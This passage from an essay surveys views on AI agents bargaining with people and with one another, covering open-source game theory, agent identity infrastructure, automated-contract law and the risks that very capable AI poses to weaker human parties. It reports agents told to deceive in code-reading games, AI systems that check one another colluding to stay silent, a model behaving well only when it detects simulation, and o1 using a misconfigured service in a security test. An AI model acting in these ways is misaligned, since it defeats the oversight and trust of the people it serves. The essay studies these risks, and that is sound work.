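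Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates outright with probability *e*, which gives the defector 3. Otherwise it sees the defection and copies it, which gives the defector 1. The defector's expected payoff is:

3*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*

This is less than 2 whenever *e* is below 1/2. Cooperating only some of the time doesn't help either, because a program that cooperates with probability *q* expects 1 + 2*e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*), which is then highest when *q* is 1.

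A smaller *e* gives better protection but takes longer. If *e* is 0.1, a constant defector's expected payoff is 1.2, and an average chain has 10 runs. If *e* is 0.01, the expected payoff is only 1.02, but the average chain has 100 runs. Because the simulating program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, its own expected payoff against a constant defector is 1 − *e*, slightly less than the 1 it could guarantee by always defecting. It therefore doesn't quite satisfy the participation constraint against every opponent, whereas FairBot does.

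This table gives the expected payoff to a player who submits each program:

| Program submitted | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with one changed comment | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − *e* |

Agents that use different methods can also cooperate, so designers don't all have to choose the same one. Oesterheld showed that his simulating program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate, and that neither player would gain by switching programs.

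Simulation gets harder with three or more players. A program that simulates two others starts up to two new simulations, each of which may start two more, and for small *e* the total can grow without end. Simulating just one of the others at random avoids this but can hide who defected first. Player 2 may be defecting only to punish player 3, and player 1 then can't tell which of them to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. Simulating programs can then achieve nearly everything in Tennenholtz's general result, including some outcomes they can't achieve without a shared list.

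### Private limits and costly breakdowns

Showing code can be risky in a negotiation. If the code of the bicycle buyer's agent contains his limit of 60, the seller's agent can read it and ask for 60. Wooldridge and colleagues note that under some older negotiation protocols, an agent could show its code knowing that the other side could not benefit, and even had an incentive to show it to avoid misunderstandings. Many negotiations lack this protection. But if both sides hide their limits, they may miss deals that would benefit both, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved.

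*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes programs that reveal private information only to programs that won't exploit it. The buyer's agent could check what the seller's program would do if it knew the buyer's limit was 60. The agent reveals the limit if the program would still split the gain evenly, and keeps it private if the program would ask for 60. The seller's agent does the same with its limit of 40, and if both reveal their limits, they trade at 50. The paper gives conditions under which such programs can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

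This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, who assumed that neither side could verify the other's value. Here, each side must be able to prove what it reveals. The seller could show a signed offer of 40 from a dealer, but it is hard to see how the buyer could prove that the bicycle is worth exactly 60 to him. He could give his agent a false limit of 55, which the agent would then honestly disclose.

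Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, address a different problem, which is that agents may bargain so hard that both principals lose. Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 2. Each can insist on having it or give way, and if both insist, they end up in a lawsuit that costs each principal 5:

| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
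| A insists | 2, 0 | −5, −5 |

The principals could agree beforehand to drop the matter and get 0 each if both agents insist. But if the agents take this into account, insisting is never worse than giving way and is sometimes better, so both would insist and neither principal would get anything.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. In this example, the principals agree to drop the matter if both agents insist, but tell their agents to treat that outcome as if it cost 5. The agents are still acting on the same payoffs, so they should make the same choices as before. Whenever they would have ended up in court, each principal saves 5, and nothing else changes. The principals don't need to estimate how likely a lawsuit was.

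The guarantee depends on the agents treating the two games alike. Each principal also has a reason to cheat by secretly telling its agent that dropping the matter involves no loss, because a bolder agent would win the prize more often. Letting the agents read each other's programs could prevent this, because each agent could then adopt the new instructions only if it saw that the other had adopted them too.

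### Language models that read code

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this research. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand such programs and write their own. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

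The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it was not just relying on labels such as "Tit for Tat". The models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but the test used only one very simple opponent, and an agent that misread one program in eight would still make many bad deals.

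Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had 10 stages. At every stage, both agents wrote a program, and the programs played 10 rounds, each able to read the other's code. Before writing the next program, each agent could also study its opponent's last one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing 10 times.

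The agents told to deceive attempted the most exploitation, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The honest agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other types. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the other side's past moves. Every pair met many times, so repetition alone could explain much of the agents' cooperation, and the results are weak evidence about strangers who meet once.

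The researchers also used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of their colour. In this game, the agents told only to maximise their score displaced both other types. Letting agents read each other's code therefore does not seem to guarantee that honest ones will become the most common.

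Duclaux and colleagues asked how much programs need to know about one another. They used eight fixed programs, including a bounded FairBot, instead of language models. When every program could read the others completely, all simulated populations ended up cooperating fully, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

They then gave each program only partial clues about which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs needed 80% confidence and the clues concerned behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the clues removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate once the clues removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that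 needed certainty could cooperate only if the clues removed all of it. The thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on what the researchers assumed about the open question of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high visibility still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

### Doubts about real agents

Most AI agents in use today run on large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove what such a network will do. An agent could simulate the other agent's network instead, but a company is unlikely to give a competitor a copy of its model, and a model that recognises a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real deal. Agents could also accept less certainty. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code, which avoids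 formal proof but allows mistakes. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two copies both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 80% if *q* is 0.9. However, this still requires a proof about a probability, which is no easier to obtain for a neural network.

The most convincing reply is that a language model can write a short program that makes the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, and the other agent can inspect that program instead of the neural network. This should work for a payment or a file transfer, where the program can carry out the whole decision. It is less useful for a promise to give good advice next month, because the advice would still come from the network.

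Reading an agent's program is no use if its owner can replace it after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing has the same problem, since an agent can behave well on every test and differently on anything else.

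A third party could solve this by running both programs, as the host does in Miller and colleagues' escrow system. Some computer chips can also sign a record of the code they are running. Both solutions require trust in the host or the chip's maker, but that party only has to run the code faithfully, not judge the deal. As with escrow, the program must also control whatever it has promised.

The last objection is that these methods may work too well. Duclaux and colleagues worry about safety methods in which AI systems check one another's work. If each system could gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported, then cooperating means both stay silent and people never learn of the problem. Duclaux and colleagues suggest limiting what such systems can find out about one another. In their simulations, full cooperation disappeared when this information fell below a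 threshold, but the threshold depended on how cautious the programs were, which a designer might not know. Hiding code would also prevent deals that people want their agents to make.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see an advantage in open code because regulators and security teams can read it too. If a short program stays silent whenever its partner does, they could spot that much more easily than the same tendency inside a neural network. Open code only helps if the agents have to act through the programs they show and the people checking them can see everything the agents can.

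## The view that consent needs public norms and institutions

Suppose the two agents settle on 50 for the bicycle, with the money in escrow until a courier delivers. A lorry hits the courier's van and bends the bicycle's front wheel. The agreement has no clause about accidents. The buyer's agent wants the money back, and the seller's agent wants it released. The escrow program can do either, but it can't determine who should bear the loss. Reading each other's code wouldn't help the agents if neither program covers the case.

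A contract is *incomplete* if it leaves out some situations that could arise, as nearly all real contracts do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that the objectives people train into AI systems are incomplete in the same way. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises their argument that incomplete contracts work between people because courts and norms outside the contract fill the gaps. A human courier who promises delivery by noon knows he shouldn't drive across somebody's garden to arrive on time, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

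People who hold the third view conclude that two consenting parties need a framework that neither of them made. Another reason they give is that an agent has little reputation to lose if its owner can delete it after one bad deal and start an identical copy under a new name. They add that a cheated buyer has no one to sue if nobody can trace the agent to a person or company.

### Finding out who is behind an agent

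*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for such a framework. It compares the framework to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. The infrastructure would trace actions to whoever is responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and undo harm.

Tracing starts with *identity binding*, which means checking the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. The identity doesn't have to be public. The bicycle buyer might learn only that the seller's agent acts for a real person, while a trusted intermediary keeps the seller's name and releases it if he takes her to court. Identity binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded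 Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

An *agent ID* would identify one running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. If an agent split a harmful task among several helpers, the ID could link the helpers back to that agent. It could also carry certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent can use or whether it deletes confidential information after a deal.

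A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. IDs can also harm honest users, since they can help attackers find valuable targets and can deter whistleblowers by reducing anonymity.

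Parts of this exist in 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and WSO2 Agent Manager among the services that manage agents' identities and access, but concludes that current protocols and products leave a legal attribution gap. For example, the signature on an A2A agent card can show that the card is genuine, but it doesn't establish who must pay if the agent breaks a promise.

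*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies voluntarily identify their agents. For example, an agent can attach a Web Bot Auth marker to its web requests or present digital credentials that others can verify. The credentials work only with counterparties that use the same standards, and they need public registries and verification services. A company that volunteers to identify its agents therefore can't make the identification useful on its own.

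### Separate channels and ways to undo harm

Chan and colleagues propose *agent channels*, which separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. If a malicious message started copying itself from agent to agent, a marketplace could close its agent channel while people went on trading. The marketplace could also admit only agents with IDs. MCP and A2A already give agents their own interfaces, though agents can bypass them by using a browser. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging agents to use the agent channel by making it faster and simpler than the human one, but warn that this incentive will weaken as agents get better at using human websites.

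Harm that isn't prevented requires a response. An AI company can't see what its agent does to other people's agents, and no company monitors an agent that a person runs on their own computer. The agents it interacts with could see the harm, so Chan and colleagues want them to be able to file incident reports. At the time of that proposal, existing reporting systems were designed for humans, and nothing committed governments or companies to act on the reports.

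*Rollbacks* would cancel or reverse an agent's actions, as banks do with fraudulent payments. Two principals could agree that a sale will be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. This protection would make people more willing to trade, but it could also make them careless about supervising their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for it as insurers do, with premiums and deductibles. Rollbacks can't undo a physical injury or the disclosure of a secret.

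These tools remain less developed than the protocols for connecting agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made preparing for failures a separate research priority because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It describes some practices for managing agents as well established, but practices for systems of many agents as still being researched.

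### Whom an agent's agreement binds

The law already supplies part of the framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 14 of the act, which Massachusetts has enacted (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The section stops a principal from escaping a contract merely because no human looked at it, but leaves the terms, and most questions about mistakes, to ordinary contract law. It is therefore narrower than Kadaboina's reading, which is that people are bound by whatever their agents accept.

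The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and thought the necessary intention came from the person who programmed and used it. They also foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt.

A newer text, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL), deals directly with unpredictable software. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on it in December 2024, and countries can enact it as their own law. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an action if the person it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it and the other party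 knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

If the bicycle buyer sets a limit of 60 and his agent signs at 70, the purchase is still his under Article 7. Article 8 probably wouldn't help him, because a seller has no reason to find 70 surprising, though she would have reason to be surprised by 7,000. The buyer therefore bears the cost of his agent's ordinary misjudgements, but the seller can't profit from an obvious malfunction. This seems sensible, since the buyer chose the agent and could have given it a payment mandate capped at 60.

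Businesses may soon have standard terms for automated contracting to add to their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms written with UNCITRAL's collaboration, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 version.

Rules about who pays don't specify how an agent should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to build law into AI systems. A system could follow the legal rules that would apply to a human in its place, interpret unclear instructions with the methods judges use, or copy the structure of legal relationships. The law of agency, for example, limits what an employee may do for an employer, sometimes requires the employee to ask first, and governs when the employee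 may pass work to someone else. An agent built on this model would check with the buyer before signing at 70.

Legal methods could also help with the bent wheel. If both agents could predict how a court would divide the loss, they could settle on that basis without going to court. They would first have to know which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the place where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the people it affects live. They present legal alignment as a minimum standard that does not replace liability.

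### Norms among people who disagree

Few people would go to court over a bicycle worth 50, so much of the enforcement has to come from norms. Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have argued that law itself depends on ordinary people punishing wrongdoing together, and that its main contribution is to give them a shared idea of what counts as wrong.

A seller who often delivers late loses little if one buyer stops dealing with her, but she loses her business if every buyer does. Buyers can act together only if they classify the same deliveries as late. Each needs to expect the others to apply the same rule, but they don't have to agree on why punctuality matters or think the rule is the best one. On this account, shared and enforced expectations can keep a group stable even if its members' values differ widely.

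Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a related argument about AI. They hold that appropriate behavior depends on the community and the setting, and that people who will never agree on values can still live together under conventions they enforce on one another. They propose that AI systems learn these conventions instead of a single set of correct values.

Hadfield and Leibo's view is close to Duettmann's argument that consent can become a Schelling point, since in both cases people follow a rule because they expect others to. But Duettmann relies on one general rule, while Hadfield and Leibo expect many local ones that change over time. Local rules can cover cases that a bare right to refuse does not, such as late deliveries and damaged wheels. They can also be unjust, because people can enforce a cruel rule as reliably as a kind one. They work only on agents that notice disapproval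 and respond to it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that AI systems may not have this "normative competence" by default.

### Agents that choose whether to have sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would join an institution that could punish them. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose between two groups, and decided how much to put in its group's common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes 1 token gets back about 0.23, so it gains by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

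In one of the two groups, members could also spend a token to give another member 1 or take away 3. The other group had no sanctions. The prompts did not suggest any goal. These are some of the results:

| Model | How often agents chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
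| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

In the human experiment that inspired this one, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and about 93% were in the group with sanctions by the end. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less than the others, and o1-mini agents contributed at most a quarter of their tokens in 69% of cases.

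All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the gap between the two kinds may have changed. The o3-mini result is more useful because it shows that consent to being governed did not make the agents cooperate. They always joined the institution but still kept almost half their tokens. Some agent also had to use the sanctions, and each had a reason to leave that cost to the others.

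### Agents under rules they did not choose

Hyland-Wood and colleagues imposed rules on agents instead. They put ten agents in a simulated town where they could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All the agents ran on a Grok model, because an earlier Grok model had produced the most violent town in the simulation they were imitating. They completed 79 runs across four studies. They had designed the technology they were testing, a shared record of signed actions, but registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data.

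In one condition, software checked every action and blocked crimes. Across the eight runs of this condition in the first two studies, the software blocked 124 attempts and no crime succeeded. Signing every action without blocking any did not make the town stable.

Punishment was much less effective. In the second study, agents committed 191 crimes over five runs without enforcement, compared with 267 when sanctions relied on witnesses and 260 when they relied on the signed record. But agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study, they could report from anywhere. When proof depended on witnesses, 42% of reports succeeded and agents committed 154 crimes. With the signed record, 92% of reports succeeded and there were 118 crimes.

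One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict". A sanctioned agent typically committed its next crime after one hour of simulated time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions do not deter agents as they deter people.

The study's figures suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of this. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points. Since that was less than the gain, a perfectly rational agent would also have kept offending. A reporting rate above 38% would have made the expected penalty larger than the gain. The study therefore doesn't show what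 Anchor would have done under sanctions strong enough to outweigh the gain from crime.

In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations. In some runs one organisation hosted the town, checked every action and judged every complaint. In others, an action took effect only if the organisations other than the agent's own accepted it. The researchers then programmed the hosting organisation to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports. These are the totals over five runs of each kind:

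| Who checked actions | Did one organisation cheat? | Crimes | Innocent agents' sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host alone | No | 0 | 0 |
| The host alone | Yes | 71 | 55 |
| The other organisations | No | 0 | 0 |
| The other organisations | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The two systems did equally well when the host was honest. A cheating host rejected all 42 genuine complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false ones. The agents kept complaining, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. The zeros in the last row follow from the design, and the agents had no means of attacking the software. The study's new finding is that these agents did not correct a corrupt institution by themselves.

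Other experiments also point towards prevention. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. But software can prevent only acts it can recognise. In the simulated town, it could block a theft but not a lie, and it could not have settled who should pay for the bent wheel.

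### Whether joining may be compulsory

People who think consent is enough also want institutions. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann rely on escrow agents, and Miller and Stiegler proposed independent ratings for digital titles. People can decline to use either. The two sides disagree about whether anyone may be forced to join an institution.

Much of the infrastructure that Chan and colleagues propose could be voluntary. They describe identity binding as an ability and not necessarily a requirement, and expect customers to prefer platforms that offer it. If buyers' agents refuse to deal with sellers they can't identify, honest sellers have a reason to identify themselves without being forced. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise expects private companies to build much of the infrastructure, because regulators can't create it alone.

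Voluntary membership works less well when the people at risk can't refuse. A buyer can avoid an anonymous agent, but an outsider it harms has no such choice. Voluntary membership also fails when those who would have to provide a protection don't want to. Online merchants, for example, may resist rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, because cancelled orders make demand hard to predict. Chan and colleagues point out that US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments, and think governments may have to intervene for agents too.

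The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act contains a small example of compulsion, a right that can't be waived by contract. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the mistake promptly, follow instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. On the first view, a buyer should be free to give up this right for a lower price. The reply is that companies would put the waiver in terms that nobody reads, and most buyers would lose the right without getting a discount. That reply is convincing for people who click through terms, but less so for two companies whose agents can read every clause and price the risk.

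The cheating host is the best argument against this view. An official registry that every agent had to use would have similar power, and traders could not move to a competitor if its operator were corrupt. But a compulsory rule doesn't need a single operator. A law could require agents to be traceable and let their owners choose among several identity providers, or let each party check the records for itself, as the three organisations did. Somebody would still have to decide which acts to forbid. In the simulated town the researchers decided, and no organisation could opt out.

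## The view that consent cannot protect a much weaker party

Contracts, escrow and courts work best when each side has something the other needs and can tell a good deal from a bad one. People who hold the fourth view expect that humans will have nothing a very capable AI needs and won't be able to judge its offers. They think people will be safe only if such an AI cares what happens to them, so they put alignment ahead of rules of consent.

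### Orangutans and bad bargains

When Duettmann posted the *Gaming the Future* chapter on AI to LessWrong, one reader replied that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans are specialised in things humans aren't, yet they have no real part in human society. The reader expects people to be in the same position among *superintelligences*, AI systems far more capable than humans at almost everything, even if those systems are open and cooperative.

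The chapter blames cruelty to animals on the lack of any arrangement for consent between species. It adds that people, unlike animals, have a chance to set boundaries before the stronger party arrives. This advantage lasts only if the boundaries still hold once people have become the weaker party.

The same reader's second objection is that people make systematic mistakes, so they can accept deals that leave them worse off by their own standards. Suppose a man's estimates of what bicycles are worth to him are right on average, but each can be off by 10 either way. A seller who can't predict his errors will offer him some bicycles he overrates and some he underrates. A seller who can predict them will offer only the bicycles he overrates, priced just below his estimate, so he will consent to every sale and lose on nearly all of them.

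The reader concludes that anyone who could detect which trades are good for people would already have solved the key parts of the alignment problem, which relying on consent was supposed to avoid. This seems mostly right. The man could hire an AI adviser to check each deal, but the adviser would have to be about as capable as the seller and want what is good for the man. Someone would still have to align that adviser, which is a smaller problem than aligning every AI in the world but of the same kind.

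### What comparative advantage leaves out

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann accept that AI may eventually outdo people at everything. They reply that even someone who excels at everything can gain by specialising and trading with others. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*, which economists credit to David Ricardo. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns:

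| Hours of work needed for | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia has worked 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

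Both countries gain because making a hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. Any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both, and here they trade at 2 buns per hot dog.

The same figures limit what Sylvania can earn. An hour of its work makes one hot dog, which Freedonia will never buy for more than 2.25 buns. That limit would stay the same if Freedonia became a hundred times faster at making both goods. So if a Sylvanian needed 3 buns for each hour worked to survive, trade would help but would not provide enough to live on. The principle guarantees only that Sylvania does at least as well as it would alone, which may be too little to survive. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses had no guarantee of survival after cars arrived, because their work was not always worth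 the cost of their hay.

The principle also compares trade only with no trade, not with seizing the other party's resources. In the example, trade saves Freedonia 1 hour. If Sylvania's land would save Freedonia 6 hours and seizing it would take 2, Freedonia would gain 4 hours by seizing the land. Yudkowsky gives the European conquest of the Americas as a real case, in which the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

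Yudkowsky mainly argues against the hope that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a shell around the Sun to capture its energy would give up very little by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. People could try to buy the sunlight, but they would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than anything the AI could make with the same light.

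This assumes that some AI would want all of that energy. Yudkowsky argues that companies would replace an AI that was content with little, and that training AI on harder problems makes it more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a bug had kept the program from starting. It found a misconfigured service, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources.

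Yudkowsky also acknowledges that kindness to humans would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared even slightly about people could keep them alive, and he doesn't think it would need a large solar system to do so.

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is more optimistic about trade. He thinks unaligned AIs may well leave people better off by producing value in exchange for their "property and services". The argument seems stronger for property than for services. A landowner can live on rent even if nobody will pay for her work, and comparative advantage doesn't provide that income. But she still needs somebody to enforce her title, and people who own nothing have no such income.

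### Losing influence one acceptable step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seeking power. It argues that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work to run. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces human labour, workers will mostly stop being paid, and what the economy produces will depend less on what people want.

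Firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind firms that let AI decide. Investors would move their money to the faster firms, and people would have less reason to train for work that AI might soon do. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist these pressures to be replaced by those who don't.

A weaker party can consent to every deal and still end up worse off. Suppose a translator could earn 80 a day in another job, and a client who now has a cheap AI alternative offers her 85. She accepts. A few years later, AI has reduced pay in the other jobs to 40, and the client offers 45. She accepts again. Both contracts satisfy the participation constraint, because it compares a deal only with her outside option on the day she signs. It doesn't prevent other people's voluntary deals from making that option worse, as they did here.

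Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute disempowerment*. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Its cultural form resembles the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions may be more vibrant than ever but who remain marginal in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

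Public institutions may not be able to prevent this. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits could become less responsive for the same reason. If it also paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

This is also a problem for the alignment-first view. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough. In the translator's story, for example, every AI could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

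In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show people sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. In the past, people have organised, resisted and changed how societies used new technology. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to provoke major social conflict, possibly before the AI arrives.

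That criticism is strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people and a strike can hurt them. It is weaker for later stages, when Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to be able to predict and shut down protests. They propose measures that could show the trend, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend unsupervised. If these figures rose and then fell because voters or workers had pushed back, that would support Jedlička's account over theirs.

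### Deals made under threat

A strong agent can also make a bad deal acceptable by making refusal worse. Suppose a shopkeeper has stock worth 10. An AI demands a payment of 4 and threatens to destroy the stock if she refuses. Destroying it would cost the AI 1.

| What happens | Shopkeeper | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves her alone | 10 | 0 |
| She pays | 6 | 4 |
| She refuses and the AI destroys the stock | 0 | −1 |

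If she believes the threat, she pays. She is then 6 better off than in the last row and the AI is 5 better off, so the payment satisfies the participation constraint and is Pareto-preferred. But she is 4 worse off than in the first row. Whether she paid voluntarily depends on which row is the *baseline*, the situation against which people judge the deal.

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would make someone worse off than in the normal or morally expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better off. The normal and morally expected courses can differ. In one of his examples, a man who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the man ought to behave. Nozick suggested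 using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

By either standard, the AI is threatening the shopkeeper. But in harder cases, people have to agree on what everyone is owed before they can say whether a deal was voluntary. This is a problem for the first view, which was attractive because it seemed to need so little agreement about values.

Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post that responds to *Gaming the Future*, gives a case in which the baseline is unclear. Running an AI produces waste heat, which hardly matters today, but a large enough population of AIs could warm Earth until biological life struggled. If people are entitled to the present climate, the AIs need their permission, but if the AIs are entitled to run their machines, people would have to pay them to stop. Requiring every interaction to be voluntary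 does not settle who has the entitlement.

AI agents may also be better at making threats believable. If the shopkeeper refuses to pay, the AI gets 0 by backing down and −1 by destroying the stock, so she might reasonably refuse and expect it to back down. But an agent that can show its code can prove that it will carry out the threat, much as FairBot can prove that it will cooperate. The shopkeeper could have her own agent prove that it never pays, so that the AI would gain nothing by threatening her. If both have already committed themselves, she loses everything and the AI loses 1. A person without such an agent has no code with which to prove that she won't pay. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann themselves warn of this disadvantage, since AI agents could use binding commitments to cooperate better with one another than people can.

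### Keeping power dispersed

Their main reply is that the world should stay multipolar, so that no single AI becomes that strong. The Foresight Institute chapter accepts some loss of speed and efficiency in exchange. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought "many, many AIs" stopping the occasional bad actor was much more likely than a single AI becoming vastly more powerful than everything else.

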